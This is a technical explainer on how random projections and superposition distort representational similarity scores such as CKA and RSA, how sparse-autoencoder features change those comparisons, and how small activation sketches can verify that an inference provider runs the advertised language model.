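Liu and colleagues assume that the features are white, meaning uncorrelated and of equal variance, that they have mean zero, and that the inputs are independent. The products xᵢx′ⱼ are then uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance. With very many inputs, the correlation between the two layers' lists therefore approaches

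score = Σᵢⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩⟨bᵢ, bⱼ⟩ / √(Σᵢⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩² × Σᵢⱼ⟨bᵢ, bⱼ⟩²)

This is the cosine similarity between the two Gram matrices, AᵀA and BᵀB, which contain the inner products between feature directions. Linear CKA has the same limit. The limit doesn't depend on the feature values, so the score compares only how the two sets of directions are arranged.

Now suppose both layers have width d and their directions are random and independent. Each feature's inner product with itself is 1 in both layers, so these terms add m to the numerator. The overlaps between different features are unrelated across layers, so their products average zero. In the denominator they are squared and don't cancel, and each sum comes to m + m(m − 1)/d. The result is

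score = d/(d + m − 1) ≈ d/(d + m)

In the running example, two layers with identical features score about 0.06, and two independent codes of 512 numbers score about 0.008. The example meets the assumptions once we subtract the average activation, which CKA does automatically.

Linear regression gives similarly low values. Predicting one layer's activations from the other's explains about d/m of the variance, or 6% for the full layers and 0.8% for the sketches. Even so, basis pursuit with the correct dictionaries could often recover the same list of features from both 512-number sketches.

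### Shared and separate matrices

The formula also applies to comparisons between checkpoints of one model, where the feature directions have changed only partly. The table assumes white features, projections with orthonormal rows and very many inputs.

| What is compared | Full layers | Sketches of 512 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| One layer with itself, same S | 1 | 1 |
| One layer with itself, separate S for each copy | 1 | 0.13 |
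| A layer and a rotated copy, same S | 1 | 0.13 |
| Same features, each direction moved to a cosine of 0.9, same S | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Same features, unrelated directions, same or separate S | 0.06 | 0.008 |

If both sketches use the same projection matrix S and the directions have hardly moved, projection adds nearly the same errors to both sets of inner products, and the score stays high. If each sketch uses its own matrix, the errors are unrelated and reduce the score to 0.13, even when the activations are identical.

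The third row shows a problem that is easy to miss when comparing training runs. At full width, RSA and CKA are unaffected by rotations, which is a main reason for using them across models. The sketches lose this invariance because applying a fixed S to a rotated layer is equivalent to applying a different projection matrix to the original layer. Using the same S for two separately trained models therefore doesn't guarantee a meaningful comparison.

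In the fourth row, the score falls even though both checkpoints have the same features. A gradual decline during training could therefore mean that the model is learning new features or only that it is rearranging old ones.

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) studies the loss from projection in neuroscience, where researchers can record only a few of the neurons in a brain region. The paper models such a recording as a Gaussian projection of the whole population. When Kang and colleagues projected activations from ResNet18, a small image classifier, CKA between the projected and original activations fell as the number of dimensions decreased. In the running example, CKA between a sketch of 512 numbers and its original layer would be only about 0.36.

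The loss can also change which of two models looks more similar to a third system. In one artificial example, the first model resembled a simulated brain along its three strongest principal components, and the second resembled it along the next three. The second scored higher with all neurons recorded, but the first scored higher with only 30, because projection scrambles weaker components more.

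Kang and colleagues partly correct for this by assuming that the variances of the principal components follow a power law. On artificial data with a true similarity of 1, their estimate was close to 1 with only about 20 neurons. However, the method recovers only the strongest components, and the running example has no clearly strong ones. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) presents another estimator, which corrects for having few inputs as well as few neurons. Even a perfect correction of this kind would only restore the full-width score, which is 0.06 for two unrelated arrangements of identical features.

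Using too few inputs causes the opposite error in ordinary CKA, because each activation's inner product with itself is large in both models, whatever features they have. With 1,000 inputs in the running example, two full layers with identical features would score about 0.81, but two with no features in common would still score 0.79. RSA avoids this problem because it leaves out each activation's inner product with itself.

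### Strong features and rank inversion

Published similarity scores are often far above 0.06, and one possible reason is that features differ in strength. If feature i has variance vᵢ, the derivation gives the same formula with m replaced by an effective number of features, (Σvᵢ)²/Σvᵢ². Adding the 64 loud directions from the section on principal components reduces this number from 65,536 to about 70. Two models that share the 64 loud features then score about 0.98 at full width and 0.88 in separate sketches, even if none of their other features match.

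The strong component may have nothing to do with the task. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that the part of a representation irrelevant to the task can completely dominate RSA and make two networks that do the same computation appear very different. The same is true of linear CKA. Removing the irrelevant part before the comparison helps, but requires a way to identify it.

Superposition can also reverse the order of scores. Suppose each of two layers has m equally strong features, a share u of which are common to both, and the layers have widths d₁ and d₂. With independent random directions,

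score ≈ u/√((1 + m/d₁)(1 + m/d₂))

In the running example, two full layers that share half their features score 0.029, while a full layer and a 512-number code of another layer with identical features score only 0.021. Ranking the pairs by score would wrongly place the second pair as less similar.

Liu and colleagues found this inversion in simulations of paired systems, each with 1,000 features, of which 70% to 100% were shared. They fixed the width of one system at 3k ln(m/k), which should be easily wide enough for a sparse decoder, and varied the other from a third of that width up to the same width. Some pairs with fewer shared features scored higher because the second system was wider. With 50 active features, for example, the formula gives 0.20 for identical features if the second system has 150 dimensions, but 0.22 for a 70% overlap if it has 450.

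Liu and colleagues suggest that superposition could help explain why larger models tend to resemble one another more, since they have more room for their features. Larger models may also learn more of the same features, and the similarity score can't show which explanation is right. Comparing sketches of equal length removes one source of inversion, but it doesn't help if one model has more features than the other or a few much stronger ones.

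### Comparing recovered features

One can avoid the effect of packing by extracting features from each model and comparing those instead. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested this with SAEs. They trained pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random starting points. Each network had to fit 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. For the features that both networks represented, almost no neuron in one network had a counterpart in the other with a correlation above 0.5.

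Matching SAE features instead of neurons raised the score substantially for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. It lowered the score for those with 8, perhaps because the two networks kept different features, in which case a low score would be correct.

They also tested image classifiers trained from different random starting points. The score rose in both tested layers of a vision transformer and in a deep layer of ResNet50, but fell in an intermediate ResNet50 layer. They suggest that the intermediate layer has simpler features with little superposition, so the SAE's errors outweighed its benefits.

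Linear regression also gave mixed results. One network's SAE features usually predicted the other network's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. Predicting SAE features from SAE features usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons, possibly because both SAEs added errors. ResNet50's SAE features predicted brain responses to photographs 13.9% better than its neurons did, and the vision transformer's SAE features predicted them 3.5% better than its neurons did.

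Liu and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data with 1,024 features. An SAE trained on the true feature values restored the similarity score to nearly 1 whenever the layer's width was at least k ln(m/k). SAEs trained only on the activations did almost as well. Both kinds of SAE did worse in narrower layers, where sparse recovery is no longer guaranteed.

They then compared 630 pairs of layers from the image encoders DINO and CLIP. In most pairs, SAE features from one layer predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's raw activations did. But they had trained the two SAEs jointly to reconstruct each other's layers, so the features were already trained to predict the target. There were also twice as many features as raw coordinates. Either advantage could raise the score even without superposition. The result held on test images not used to train the SAEs, which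 rules out simple memorisation, but the joint training or the extra features might still explain it.

Neither paper tests language models, and agreement between SAE features is only as informative as the SAEs are reliable.

### Fingerprints for checking inference

Many companies run openly available language models for customers, who can't see whether the provider really uses the advertised version. A provider could save money by quantising the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use sketches to check for this. Their method, Activation-DiFR, works as follows:

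1. The provider and the verifier agree on a random seed, which gives both of them the same projection matrix with orthogonal rows.
2. The provider generates the text and stores a short sketch of the activation at some or all tokens.
3. The verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the same text, including the generated tokens, and applies the same projection.
4. The verifier measures the Euclidean distance between the two sketches at each token and averages it over several tokens. A large average indicates that the provider ran something different.

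The verifier can't require an exact match, because even honest runs differ slightly. Computers round after every addition, so adding numbers in a different order changes the result, and the order depends on the hardware and the number of requests being processed. The verifier therefore has to learn from known honest runs how large a distance is normal.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 2,000 prompts. The table shows the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. One deviation used 4-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones. The other, subtler one used 8-bit numbers for the cache, which holds intermediate results from earlier tokens. The strict score is computed only over thresholds with fewer than 1% false positives, and 0.5 again means guessing.

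| Tokens averaged | 4-bit weights, AUROC | 4-bit weights, strict | 8-bit cache, AUROC | 8-bit cache, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.67 | 0.921 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.985 | 0.951 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

Two tokens are enough for a nearly perfect AUROC on 4-bit weights, though a verifier who can accept very few false alarms should use four. A method that checks only the generated tokens needed about 300 to reach a similar AUROC.

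The sketches can be tiny. Karvonen and colleagues tried sketches of 1 to 64 numbers per token, counted each number as one byte, and also skipped some tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, detecting the 8-bit cache with a strict score of 0.999 took 10 bytes per 32 tokens. The earlier fingerprint described in *TOPLOC* (2025), made from the largest values in the final layer, needed twice as many. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with different GPUs for the provider and the verifier, the sketches needed 232 bytes per 32 tokens and TOPLOC needed 1,024. Even 232 bytes is less than a hundredth of what the running example's sketches would take.

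These error rates depend on which differences count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one alternative implementation changed the model's choice of tokens about as much as the 8-bit cache did. Karvonen and colleagues excluded it from the honest group in their main analysis. If they had included it, the 8-bit cache would probably have been much harder to detect.

Activation-DiFR didn't detect a wrong random seed for choosing tokens or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the choice is). The strict scores for both changes stayed near 0.51 even with 16 tokens. This is expected, since both settings affect only the choice of the next token, and the verifier recomputes the activations from whichever tokens the provider chose. A dishonest provider could generate the text another way and then run the correct model on it to get valid fingerprints. That would save little,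 because running the model takes most of the compute.

The verifier must also have the model's weights and repeat the computation, although processing a finished text is faster than generating it. Cryptographic proofs can make repeating the computation unnecessary, but they are slow. *TOPLOC* cites a system that takes 986 seconds to generate one proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

A fingerprint of one layer can't detect changes that hardly affect that layer. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports that TOPLOC missed several such attacks, including noise in early layers, small edits to the weights and swapped names in the prompt. Sketching several layers would make these changes harder to hide.

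### Detecting a change and naming it

Fingerprints work with a handful of numbers because the verifier already has the activation that the provider should have produced. Subtracting it removes all the unchanged features, so they cause no interference. The verifier then only has to check whether the difference is longer than rounding errors can explain.

For example, suppose a changed model drops 10 of the 50 active features and activates 10 others in their place. The difference between the activations then consists of 20 feature directions and has a length of about 4.5. Suppose also that rounding errors have a length of 1 and are spread evenly over all directions. With 8 numbers per sketch and a threshold that gives 1% false positives, the verifier would miss the change in about 0.15% of tokens. This calculation doesn't depend on the width of the layer or the number of features.

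Identifying the 20 features that changed takes far more numbers. The verifier needs the dictionary, and basis pursuit needs about 226 numbers even without rounding errors, by the formula from the section on listing active features. That is still fewer than the 494 needed to list all 50 active features in one activation, because the subtraction removes the 40 that didn't change.

Quantisation is a harder case because it changes all the weights slightly, which probably shifts many features by small amounts. The difference would then not be sparse, so a sparse decoder could not reduce it to a short list of changed features. A fingerprint can still detect the change, because small shifts in many features also add to the length of the difference.
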